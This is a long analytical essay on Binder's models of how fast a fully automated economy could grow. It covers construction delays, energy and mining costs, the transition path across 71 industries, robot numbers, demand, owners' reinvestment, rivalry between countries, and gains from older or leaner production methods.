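In the full model with emergency running, average waits of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment lower growth from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. With average waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, growth would be 0.46 per year and the economy would double in a year and a half. An average wait of two years means four years of construction, about as long as the slowest chip plants take now, so growth would remain far above anything in history even if every building took that long.

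Binder later gave each industry its own delay and got a growth rate of 0.68, close to the 0.63 he found for a similar case with only two delays. These delays cover the time needed to make and install things, but not the time customers wait in line. Buyers of large transformers and gas turbines may wait years, mostly because other orders come first. Leaving out the queue makes sense for an economy whose industries already have the right proportions, because the transformer makers would be expanding as fast as their customers, but it would make less sense while the economy is still reaching those proportions.

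His fastest scenario also assumes that permits and other paperwork take no time. It keeps some physical minimums, such as the time it takes for concrete to harden and for a chip plant to raise its share of working chips. But no AI can remove permits through intelligence alone, and a government that kept today's procedures would add directly to the delay.

### What ore and energy would cost

A growing economy has to dig poorer ore and drill deeper wells. Binder models this by raising the capital that mines need per tonne. Copper ore has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to about 0.5%, and halving the grade means processing twice as much rock. He expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and most other ores about one and a half times as much. These increases lower the growth rate by only about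 0.02 a year, because metal mining is a small part of the economy.

Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and Binder estimates that about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. He estimates that doubling the capital stock with today's methods would take 0.7–1 trillion barrels, and that building five times today's stock would take 2.5–3.5 trillion. At one doubling a year, oil would run out within about three years. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

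The alternative is to run nearly everything on electricity. The next table shows growth with emergency running, using the costs projected for 2030 and excluding construction delays.

| Energy source | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels as now | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
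| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar power slows growth because a solar farm has to be paid for before it produces anything, whereas a gas plant is cheap to build and its fuel costs are spread over decades. This matters most when an economy is growing quickly. At 2023 costs, solar with four hours of battery storage would allow growth of only 0.37 per year, or a doubling every 1.9 years. That much storage would not last a winter night, and Binder says his model leaves out the transmission lines and backup a real grid needs. Growth on a mainly solar grid would probably be slower still, unless the technology improved beyond these projections.

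For his overall estimate, Binder doubles the capital needed for mining, oil and gas to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. He also adds average waits of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| Growth per year | Present hours | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With mining and energy costs as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
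| With delays as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

His headline range of 0.59 to 0.95, in the last two columns, looks a little optimistic about energy. Doubling the capital for mining and fuel lowers growth with emergency running to 0.70, but his own calculation for solar power with batteries gives 0.45. If delays reduced that figure roughly as the one-industry formula suggests, growth would be around 0.40 and the economy would double every 1.7 years. A doubling time between one and two years therefore seems a fairer summary for an economy that avoids fossil fuels and uses present technology. Growth would be slower still if people consumed some of the output.

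### How far to trust the method

The calculation keeps every production method as it was in 2017. This probably makes the result too low, since factories without people could use cheaper methods and equipment. But the calculation, like the AK model, ignores the gradual slowdown that a fixed input such as land would cause.

The age of the data matters less. Binder finds that the growth rate implied by American production methods has more than halved since 1947, because industry now uses more machinery per unit of output. If that trend has continued, tables for 2026 would give a rate perhaps a tenth lower than those for 2017.

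Measuring everything in dollars causes problems when one industry makes very different things, but not when it makes a single product. If the price of steel doubled, the changes to the entries for steel would cancel out, and g would stay the same. The tables, however, put many kinds of machinery into one row, which implies that the economy can turn a dollar of one kind into a dollar of another at no cost. They would therefore not show a shortage of ASML's machines, or of a particular bearing or gear.

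The capital figures are rougher than the number of industries suggests, because the government reports capital for only about 70 groups of industries and Binder gives every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output. He also uses the net value of capital, which counts old equipment at its depreciated value. A ten-year-old press may be worth a third of its original price and still stamp as many parts as a new one, but a growing economy has to buy new ones. If new plants cost a third more per unit of output than the accounts imply, growth in the two-industry example would fall from 0.61 to 0.44.

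The tables also describe a country that trades, but Binder treats the economy as closed. He therefore has to assume that American industries could make whatever American factories import, such as ASML's machines, with the methods used for the nearest equivalents. This is a smaller problem for an industrial explosion across several countries, because they could trade with one another.

Each of these faults could change the doubling time by months, and several together could perhaps double it. They are very unlikely to bring growth back to 3% a year, which in the two-industry example would take five and a half times as much capital per unit of output. When Binder multiplies the capital for all mining and fuel extraction by 20, the economy in his model with emergency running still doubles in about four years, before accounting for delays. This strongly supports the conditional claim that an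 economy able to make everything it needs without people could grow many times faster than today's.

However, this result depends mostly on von Neumann's requirement that nothing comes from outside, which for labour means full automation. If production still needed some human work, labour would be one more good in the table. With fixed production methods, its slow growth would eventually limit how fast everything else could grow, though workers freed from other tasks could delay that limit for several doublings.

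## From today's economy to the first doubling

An economy can grow at its von Neumann rate only if its industries have the right relative sizes, and in rich countries today they don't. Machinery, for example, makes up 1.1% of American output, compared with 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Much of the rest of the economy produces consumer goods and services. A bakery can't make lathes, so the economy can't grow that fast until the industries that make machines are much larger. If machinery output doubled every six months while all other output stayed constant, it would take about two years to reach 17.1% of the total.

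### A small automated sector inside an ordinary economy

The simplest way to estimate the wait is to imagine a group of investors who build a fully automated sector within today's economy. The sector has capital K and reinvests everything it produces, so it grows at the rate g. Each year it also receives a fraction f of national output Y from the ordinary economy. Its capital therefore grows by

dK/dt = gK + fY

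If the sector starts from nothing and the ordinary economy stays the same size, its capital after t years is

K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If producing one unit of output a year takes k units of capital, this happens when K = kY. Y then cancels out, which leaves

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gk/f)

Suppose g is 0.6 and k is 3, roughly the American ratio of capital to yearly output. With f at 13%, gk/f is 1.8/0.13, or about 14, and the doubling takes 4.5 years.

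| Share of national output invested in the new sector | First doubling if g = 0.6 | First doubling if g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 5% | 6.0 years | 9.8 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 23 years |

Binder gets similar results, about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. He treats 13% as a rough upper limit because that is the share of American GDP that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and most other output would be useless to an automated factory.

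Cutting the investment 130-fold adds only about eight years because the new sector makes up the difference by growing, which takes seven doublings of a little over a year each. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it adds two and a half years in the first row and ten years in the last.

Both ends of the table are somewhat optimistic. If investors diverted the whole 13%, nobody would replace worn-out machines and houses in the ordinary economy, yet the formula assumes that economy stays the same size. At the low end, 0.1% of a GDP of about $30 trillion is $30 billion a year. A single modern chip plant costs $10–25 billion, so for years the sector would be too small to own a full set of industries and would have to buy chips and much else from outside. The formula assumes instead that the sector grows at the full rate from the start.

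### Planning the transition for 71 industries

The formula also assumes that investors can buy whatever the new sector needs. Machine tools are in short supply, so Binder built a more detailed model in which every industry has to grow from its present capacity. It uses the 2017 input-output tables, grouped into 71 sectors because the 398-sector version took too long to solve. The coarser tables lower the maximum growth rate with emergency running from 0.79 to 0.71 a year.

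An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capital to build for it. No industry can produce more than its plants allow, and new capital must come from the output left after production, replacement and consumption. In the basic version, people consume exactly what they do now, net exports stay the same, and production methods change only in that robots and AI replace workers.

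The planner's ultimate goal has very little effect on what to build first. Suppose the goal is to make as many shoes as possible in twenty years. Shoe factories cannot make more factories, so the planner does better to expand machinery, metals and construction in their fastest-growing proportions and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey likewise goes out of the way to reach a motorway and leaves it close to the destination. The result holds only over long periods. A planner who wanted shoes next year would build shoe factories at once.

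On the best path, machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now that a small shift of resources increases production a lot. Construction takes longer. Electricity and other utilities are slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder measures the economy's overall size by its energy output.

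| Time for energy output to double | Present hours | Emergency running |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Any doubling at the maximum rate | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached the proportions that allow the fastest growth. The cost of robots and computing hardly affects the schedule. If both were free, the first doubling at present hours would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3.

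Longer running hours help much more, but the 2.4-year figure is hard to believe as it stands. It depends on existing plants running day and night from the start, when there are almost no robots to work the extra shifts. Former office workers could fill some of those shifts if they could learn the jobs in time.

### Adding construction delays and consumption

These times also assume that a new power station produces electricity as soon as the planner pays for it, and that consumption never rises. Holding consumption flat would require investing over 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth, which no population is likely to accept during a boom. The next table relaxes both assumptions, with emergency running throughout. The share invested includes replacing worn-out capital, and consumption of each product can rise but not fall below today's level.

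| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

In the middle case, with half of output invested and a half-year delay, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. This is close to the schedule in Binder's August essay, about four years and then another two.

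Investing more than 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. In most of the table, construction delays add more time than consumption does. Going from no delay to a half-year delay adds about as much time as cutting investment from 70% to 30%.

The delay is again an average wait, which for a building is about half the construction time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days but most factories take one to two years. At that pace, the average delay would be six months to a year for buildings and less for most equipment, so the half-year column fits fairly good construction by today's standards. The one-year column would fit an economy where large power projects kept running late.

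### How many robots the transition takes

With robots at $30,000 each, the emergency-running model has about 20 million of them by the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Twenty million robots would cost $600 billion, or about two months of current American investment in physical capital. If each did the work of four people, they could replace 80 million workers, about half the American workforce. Money for robots therefore does not limit the first doubling.

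Binder finds this path broadly consistent with Epoch AI's production estimates, but the match is looser than that suggests because the estimates are global and Binder's model covers only the United States. Denain and Rivière consider it plausible that humanoid makers could go from 200,000 robots a year to 10 million within three years. Makers would then have built a total of seven or eight million robots by the end of that period, and about 18 million after one more year even if annual output stopped growing. Most of that production would probably be Chinese. To match Binder's path, American companies would have to expand far faster than Epoch's estimates imply, or the country would have to import robots on a large scale, which the model does not allow for.

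### Why scrapping existing capital helps little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, far more than the automated sector would need at first. Converting some of this might be quicker than building from nothing.

To test the idea, Binder lets the planner demolish capital in any industry and reuse part of it, such as machinery or the value of a building, as if it were new. Even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share, the first doubling of energy output comes only a few months earlier.

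One reason is that most of this capital is used to make consumer goods and services, and the planner is not allowed to reduce consumption. The other is that the surplus is mostly in houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which are oversized compared with the fastest-growing economy but can't be turned into steel mills. Delaying purchases of cars and refrigerators makes almost no difference either, since durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

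Todd's suggestion of converting car plants to make robots is consistent with this. A converted plant could produce robots sooner, but robots are a small part of what the economy has to build, and the conversion would not add the other things it needs, such as power stations.

### Why prices could rise first

A planner could assign steel to a robot factory, but in a market, investors would have to outbid the steel's current buyers. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers as soon as AGI makes automated factories profitable, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Higher prices would make it worthwhile to restart idle factories and run others harder. He thinks factories might employ more people during this period, even though the investment is meant to replace human workers.

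One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gave computer memory as an example of such a squeeze. Another worried about its effect on people, whose wages could fall as robots spread while demand from the AI boom raised the price of energy and raw materials. Interest rates could also rise sharply, the second reader feared, because lenders could earn more by investing in AI. People who had lost well-paid jobs could then be unable to refinance their debts.

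High interest rates would help a market shift resources to factories, as the planner does in the model. They would discourage people from building houses or buying cars on credit, which would free builders and steel. But unlike the planner, a market doesn't have to keep everyone's consumption at today's level. Without help from governments, some households would probably consume less during the first few years. That might make the build-out go a little faster, but it would also give those households a good reason to vote to stop it.

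The squeeze should ease sooner for some goods than for others. Machines would probably become cheaper again well before electricity did, because machinery output can double within months.

### Full automation on the first day

The model starts with machines that can already do every job. In practice, companies would need time to notice the opportunity, raise money and learn how to build with robots before the four or five years in the table could begin. But much of the shift towards robots, chips and power stations may happen before automation is complete, which would shorten the wait. Binder leaves out both effects because he considers them at least as uncertain as the construction delays.

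The first doubling may not need full automation. By the reasoning behind his one-task-in-twenty example, if machines did half of all tasks, the people they replaced could double the work done on the other half. That would be enough labour for one doubling, provided that people could move to the remaining jobs. A second doubling would require machines to do three-quarters of the tasks. At the start, therefore, it matters less whether automation is complete than whether there are enough robots.

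Binder doesn't consider slow adoption a serious objection. He argues that a few more years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that companies will take on AI workers much as they take on skilled employees. His argument is more convincing for software than for factories, because a company can start using an AI system the day it comes out but has to wait for someone to build the robots.

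### Perfect planning

The planner's foresight is a more generous assumption. The planner knows years ahead how many machine tools, transformers and steel mills the economy will need, and never builds too many or too few. No market with the same methods and starting point could do better, so the times in the tables are minimums. In a market, a gear manufacturer has to guess whether the boom will last before it pays for a plant that takes two years to build, and waiting for firm orders would delay its customers too.

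In the seeding model, cutting investment from 13% of output to 1% delays the first doubling by only about four years. Shortages of particular machines are harder to model, because the 71 sectors are so broad that the planner can freely switch capacity from tractors to gas turbines.

Assuming fixed production methods biases the estimate in the other direction, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* calls this assumption too conservative. But new methods need new equipment, which companies would have to design and install during the same few years. The complaint posted with Moorhouse's interview, that Binder shows what is possible rather than what is likely, is fairer for these first years than for later growth. With 30% investment and a one-year delay, energy output doubles in a little under seven years, which looks closer to what a market economy could manage than the 4.3-year case. Even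 that doubling would be more than three times as fast as one at 3% annual growth.

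## Who would buy the output and why owners would reinvest it

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, an imaginary planner can order a steel mill without finding anyone to buy the steel. In a market, the mill needs paying customers, and a common objection to the hypothesis is that there would be none. On this view, factories exist to make things people want, but nobody needs a new car every other day, and people who had lost their wages to robots couldn't afford one. Investors would expect this and stop building. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which firms automate their way to "boundless productivity and zero demand".

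The objection combines three independent claims: that people will soon have everything they want, that those who want more will have no money, and that investment is pointless unless consumers eventually buy the result.

### Would people run out of things to want?

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The estimate leaves out things that only cheap production would make affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

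In Binder's example of an economy that reinvests half of its output, output doubles every 20 months. People would receive the other half, compared with four-fifths today, so output would have to rise about 16-fold to give them ten times as much as they get now. That would take four doublings, or less than seven years at full speed. Satiation therefore can't prevent an industrial explosion from starting, but it could end one within a decade unless people found new things to want.

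People might well buy the output. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman gives the example of childcare. One person cannot look after a child day and night, so families who want constant help need a team, but a good robot nanny would not need sleep. Shulman estimates that the solar energy people could sustainably use on Earth would power about 10,000 human-sized robots per person. Probably no one would want that many, but even one each would mean eight billion robots, which would take 800 years to make at the ten million a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by 2030.

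However, Binder's tenfold figure measures what people lack rather than what they could pay for. Most of the gap is in poor countries.

### Would the buyers have any money?

About two-thirds of all output now goes to labour, as the economist Anton Korinek says on the podcast Clearer Thinking. If machines took over all of that work, most people would lose their main income. But whatever a buyer pays for a product reaches someone as wages, profit, interest, rent or tax, so the income would go instead to the owners of the machines and to the governments that tax them. Total demand would then depend on what they did with it.

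Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model what happens if owners spend very little. In their model, many firms sell to a market that includes one another's workers. Suppose AI can do a $100 job for $30, and a displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage elsewhere. The worker is left $70 short, half of which would have been spent on the industry's products. Replacing the worker therefore saves the employer $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35. If there are a hundred firms, the employer's share of that loss is 35 cents, so it automates the job, and the other firms do the same. With these numbers, firms in a very competitive industry automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

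The result counts against the demand objection, because every firm in the model foresees the fall in sales and automates anyway. A shortage of customers would hurt profits without stopping the layoffs. The model also reveals little about a build-out, since in its basic version output is fixed, owners buy nothing from the industry, and nobody buys machines to expand. The problem shrinks if owners spend some of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also note that if AI raises output, prices fall and each dollar buys more.

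*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) tracks how a simulated economy uses its output as it automates. When the level of automation rises from 0 to 0.25, consumption falls from 89% to 74% of output, and the share that replaces worn-out capital doubles from 11% to 22%. Output falls by 12% because automation in this model removes 18% of the labour input but raises productivity by less than 5%. The result illustrates the risk of mediocre automation, which takes people's wages without producing much in return, but it is a poor guide to machines that can fully replace workers.

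Owners may also live in another country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) looks at Britain, where the profits from AI could go to a company in San Francisco or Shenzhen. A British wealth tax could not reach the company's intellectual property, so the paper proposes taxing the value at the border. The buyers an industrial explosion needs can be anywhere in the world, so it could go ahead while demand in Britain shrank. For the same reason, it could go ahead without ever supplying the people whose needs make up most of Binder's tenfold figure.

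### Can machines be the customers?

Factories can sell to other factories. In an economy that reinvests half of its output, half of the sales are to firms buying excavators, lathes and power stations. Governments can also buy weapons, and that demand does not depend on consumers. In an online discussion of the hypothesis, one commenter argued that there is no upper limit on what can be spent on an arms race or on a project to remake the world for an ideology or religion.

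Workers' savings now finance some investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* examines when automation can continue without them. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which 55 go to the owners of machines and AI and 45 to workers. Owners save 30% of their income, workers save 10%, and continued automation costs 20 units a year. Owners save only 16.5 units, so automation also depends on the 4.5 units that workers save.

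If further automation moves 20 units of income from workers to owners, owners save 22.5 and can pay for everything themselves. Even if output fell by 5 units at the owners' expense, they would save 21, which would still be enough. One of the paper's less obvious results is that automation can become self-financing even while it shrinks the economy, because it moves income to those whose savings pay for more automation.

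Automation would instead stall if the 20 units went to foreign owners who invested elsewhere. Domestic owners would still save 16.5 units and workers only 2.5, for a total of 19. Falling wages cut off the money for automation only if the new recipients of that income save less of it than the workers did, or invest their savings in another country.

Investors still want something for their money eventually. A mine can supply a steelworks that supplies a maker of mining machines, and all three can report profits as long as the others keep expanding. If investors came to doubt that anyone would ever want the three firms' output for anything but supplying one another, the price of machines would collapse and construction would stop. The third claim is therefore partly right. The final buyers don't have to be wage earners or buy soon, but somebody with money must have a purpose that more output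 would serve.

Some rich people seem to value wealth for its own sake. Wealthy households keep saving at high rates, but if people saved only to spend later, the richest should eventually start to run down their fortunes. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) examines a standard model of saving for later spending, in which the saving rate of the richest drops below −100%. A version in which people also enjoy being wealthy fits better, with saving rates of 18%, 28% and 53% at three points in the wealth distribution. If the appeal of extra wealth fades more slowly than that of extra consumption, the saving rate approaches 100%.

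This makes heavy reinvestment by a small class of owners more plausible. But owners who want more wealth could buy land and paintings instead of building factories, which would bid up the prices of those assets. They would be more likely to choose factories if factories could copy themselves in a year or two.

### How much would owners choose to reinvest?

Economists usually approach this question as if one planner decided for everyone. Reinvesting a unit of output gives people more later, but the planner values later consumption less because people are impatient and might not live to enjoy it. Economists express this as a discount rate. People will also be richer by then, so an extra unit will mean less to them. The number η (eta) is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra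 unit if η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

The planner reinvests until the gain from waiting just matches these two losses:

maximum rate = discount rate + η × growth

Rearranging gives the standard savings rule:

growth = (maximum rate − discount rate)/η

Binder's maximum growth rate is 0.59 a year, after allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining. With a discount rate of 0.10 and η at 1.5, growth is (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 0.33 a year. Output then doubles every 2.1 years, compared with every 1.2 years at the maximum rate, and the economy reinvests about 55% of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives almost the same growth rate, 0.32, or 0.57 if factories run every hour of the week.

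The next table varies both numbers, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Discount rate | η = 1 | η = 1.35 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.57 (1.2 years) | 0.42 (1.6 years) | 0.38 (1.8 years) | 0.29 (2.4 years) |
| 0.10 | 0.49 (1.4 years) | 0.36 (1.9 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) | 0.25 (2.8 years) |
| 0.30 | 0.29 (2.4 years) | 0.21 (3.2 years) | 0.19 (3.6 years) | 0.15 (4.8 years) |

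Binder cites a 2018 survey in which Drupp and colleagues asked more than 200 economists what value of η to use. The most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. Estimates by other methods mostly fall between 1 and 2. All this evidence comes from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether these values would hold for people whose consumption doubled every two years.

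High saving seems less of a sacrifice when growth is this fast. At first, people in an economy that reinvests 20% consume almost twice as much as people in the economy that reinvests 55%. But their economy grows at 0.12 a year instead of 0.33, so consumption in the high-saving economy overtakes theirs in less than three years and is more than four times as high after ten.

Fear of catastrophe discourages saving, because the future that people are saving for may not come. If owners thought that each year carried a 20% chance of losing everything, whether to war, confiscation or an AI disaster, the discount rate would rise by about 0.2, which is roughly the case in the bottom row of the table. A yearly chance of about 40% would stop growth altogether if the other numbers stayed the same. Binder says such fears could matter but doesn't estimate their size. The rule also treats the danger as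 fixed. If building faster made a disaster more likely, people would have a stronger reason to slow down than the table shows.

Binder himself doesn't trust the rule much. *Part 2* of his series says there is no good reason to believe any particular model of saving in an economy changing so quickly. Fear of a disaster or tempting new consumer goods would lower saving, while fear of a rival would raise it.

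### Rivals who reinvest more

A country or company that grows slowly loses ground to faster competitors, a risk that a single planner doesn't face. Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year if they reinvested everything. One does so, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. The first is e^0.8, or about 2.2, times as large as the second after two years, and more than seven times as large after five.

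No country could reinvest everything, because its people have to eat. If the first country reinvested 80%, it would be ahead by a factor of 1.6 after two years and 3.3 after five. Reinvesting more than about 70% does not shorten the transition from today's economy, so early on a country would gain more from starting sooner than from saving more. Binder notes that with output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and that an automated economy could use that production to make drones and artillery shells without needing workers.

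Davidson and MacAskill go further in the Forethought podcast, arguing that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, and in that time its weapons would also improve. A country that doubles its output by copying existing factories has only twice as many of the same weapons, so the claim holds only if research speeds up along with production.

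Competition between investors would have a similar effect within a country. Suppose 1% of capital belongs to people who reinvest everything, and the owners of the other 99% reinvest half. At a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year, the first group's capital would catch up with the second's in about 16 years, so the average owner's tastes would matter less in the long run. But the economy would be about two hundred times larger by then, so other limits would probably have slowed its growth first.

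Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that authoritarian states could have a structural advantage, and might win the race to industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. *Regimes and industrialization*, which covers most of the world's countries over 200 years, gives this some historical support. It concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. It argues that autocrats have different supporters, security threats and policy tools, all of which favour heavy industry. A government that can hold down consumption and override local objections would have much the same advantages in building robot factories.

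The usual counterargument is that autocracies innovate poorly. *Authoritarianism a force unchained* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) finds this true of most of them, with China a partial exception, because innovation depends on open argument and tolerance of failure. That weakness would matter less in the first doublings, which mostly require building more of what engineers already know how to build. It might also matter less later if AI did most of the inventing. Democracies can also mobilise when they feel threatened, as American aircraft production in the Second World War showed. The autocratic advantage therefore seems modest, and largest if democracies see no emergency.

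### Could people choose slower growth?

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in Forethought's research note that people may decide not to automate all physical work. Binder doubts a ban would work because the build-out could easily move elsewhere. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go up in another. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI.

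This argument assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere, which fits poorly with Binder's own calculations. The loop needs machine tools, steelworks, chip plants and hundreds of other industries, and few countries have most of them. A small country that defied a ban would have to import much of its equipment for years, largely from the countries enforcing the ban. Mines, power stations and factories are also hard to hide from satellites. A few industrial powers could therefore probably enforce a ban for some time, though getting them to trust one another enough to agree on one looks harder.

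Taxes could slow automation without banning it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend charging firms for the sales that their layoffs cost other firms. In the example with the $100 job, the tax would be about $35 per job. It would halve automation and, if the government returned the money to the firms, raise their profits. Business owners as well as workers might support such a tax. However, one country's tax would not slow automation in rival countries.

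Rich societies might also prefer other things to more output. A taste for leisure would slow the loop only while it needed human workers, since robots would keep producing while people rested. Human services such as singing or babysitting take few machines away from other uses, and Shulman doubts that people would buy many such services. If incomes were roughly equal, people would have to work about an hour to buy an hour of someone else's childcare, while a robot could do the job better for almost nothing.

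Growth could conflict with people's wish for an undisturbed environment, because mines, factories and solar farms need land. Shulman points out that building restrictions in cities such as New York and San Francisco push housing prices to several times the cost of construction, so people in wealthy places already give up a great deal to keep their surroundings as they are. He expects builders to go where governments let them, as they have in China and Dubai. If he is right, local objections would mostly change where factories are built.

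People may also become more cautious as they grow richer, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But the economist Phil Trammell argues in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that new goods can reverse this. If growth keeps producing things people badly want, getting richer may make them less willing to give up consumption for safety.

People who want slower growth may not get to decide. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. Binder warns that full automation would end that dependence and could make every state resemble a petrostate, whose rulers live off oil revenue and can ignore the public. If so, voters would find it easier to slow the build-out before it began than after robots had replaced them.

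## How better robots and factories would speed up the growth

Owners who reinvested most of their output would also look for ways to make each factory pay for the next one sooner. Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. Growth could speed up if owners made better use of known methods, if machines became cheaper as factories made more of them, or if AI developed new technology. Binder thinks the assumption of fixed technology would fail within a few doublings, by which time AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

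### Better use of known methods

Part 3 of Binder's series considers only methods that someone has already used. The most certain saving is on things that companies buy only because they employ people. An automated mining company, for example, would not need offices, staff lunches, payroll systems or driver's cabs. Binder removes the cost of offices entirely and cuts the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings by 10%, because cabs, washrooms and car parks would no longer be needed.

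With emergency running, these cuts raise the growth rate from 0.79 to 1.15 a year if there are no construction delays, but only from 0.68 to 0.88 with the shortest delays Binder considers achievable.

Better management would add less. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90% of the others produces roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AGI could supply, such as good management, research and software. Some of the gain would come from saving labour, which is worth little when robots are cheap. Binder's estimate is far lower than the factor of 3 that Davidson and Hadshar use for better-run firms.

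Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose a sturdy press costs $100,000 and loses a thirtieth of its value each year, while a flimsier one that does the same work costs $80,000 and loses a tenth. Each press's yearly cost is its price times the sum of the interest rate and the fraction of its value it loses each year.

| Return available elsewhere | Sturdy press, yearly cost | Flimsy press, yearly cost |
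|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8,300 | $12,000 |
| 60% | $63,300 | $56,000 |

The sturdy press is the better buy at today's interest rates, but the flimsy one would be better in an economy that doubles every year or so, because the $20,000 it saves could go into another machine that starts earning at once. Some equipment can't be made much lighter, though, such as foundations, which have to carry a load, and power cables, which have to carry a current.

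### Why the methods of 1947 copy themselves faster

Binder calculates that if labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have reproduced its capital more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Since 1947, industry has become more productive mainly by replacing workers with machinery, so it now has more capital to reproduce for each tonne of steel it makes.

Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs much more machinery. Suppose the extra machinery costs $50 million. At $70,000 a worker, the modern mill saves about $3.2 million a year in wages, which is more than the $2.5 million of annual interest on the machinery at 5%. In Binder's automated economy, robots and computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the wage, so the saving shrinks to $250,000 a year. The $50 million spent on the machinery could instead earn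 $30 million a year at a 60% return, so the old mill is a much better investment.

To see how much this could help, Binder lets the economy use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He finds 97 of the 398 industries similar enough over time to compare. Each method comes with the whole supply chain of its year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 builders and law firms. Robots and computers always come from 2017. The cheapest combination uses methods mostly from the earliest years for heavy industrial goods and mostly from 1987 for machinery.

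| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour in place of machinery | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6½ months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without offices | 1.12 | 7½ months |
| Old methods for all comparable goods, without offices, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4½–5 months |

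All these figures assume emergency operation and very short construction delays. Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

Binder is most confident in the savings on offices and less confident in those from management, shorter-lived equipment and the switch from machinery to labour. The evidence on that switch comes from small changes in wages, but he applies it to a fall of more than 90%. The AI model Claude estimated how much lighter each type of equipment could be, with no measurements to support its numbers. The comparisons with old methods are also less reliable for machinery, which he compares by inflation-adjusted sales, than for steel and electricity, which have physical units. A rate of about 1 therefore looks well supported for an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels, but rates near 2 depend on several uncertain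 savings working at once.

### Learning from production

These savings happen once. Growth would keep accelerating if machines kept getting cheaper, because an economy that can make its machines at half the cost can copy itself twice as fast. In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable experience curve for robots, so they collect figures from other industries.

| Industry | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
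|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 |
| Robots (an investment firm's figure, without published data) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |

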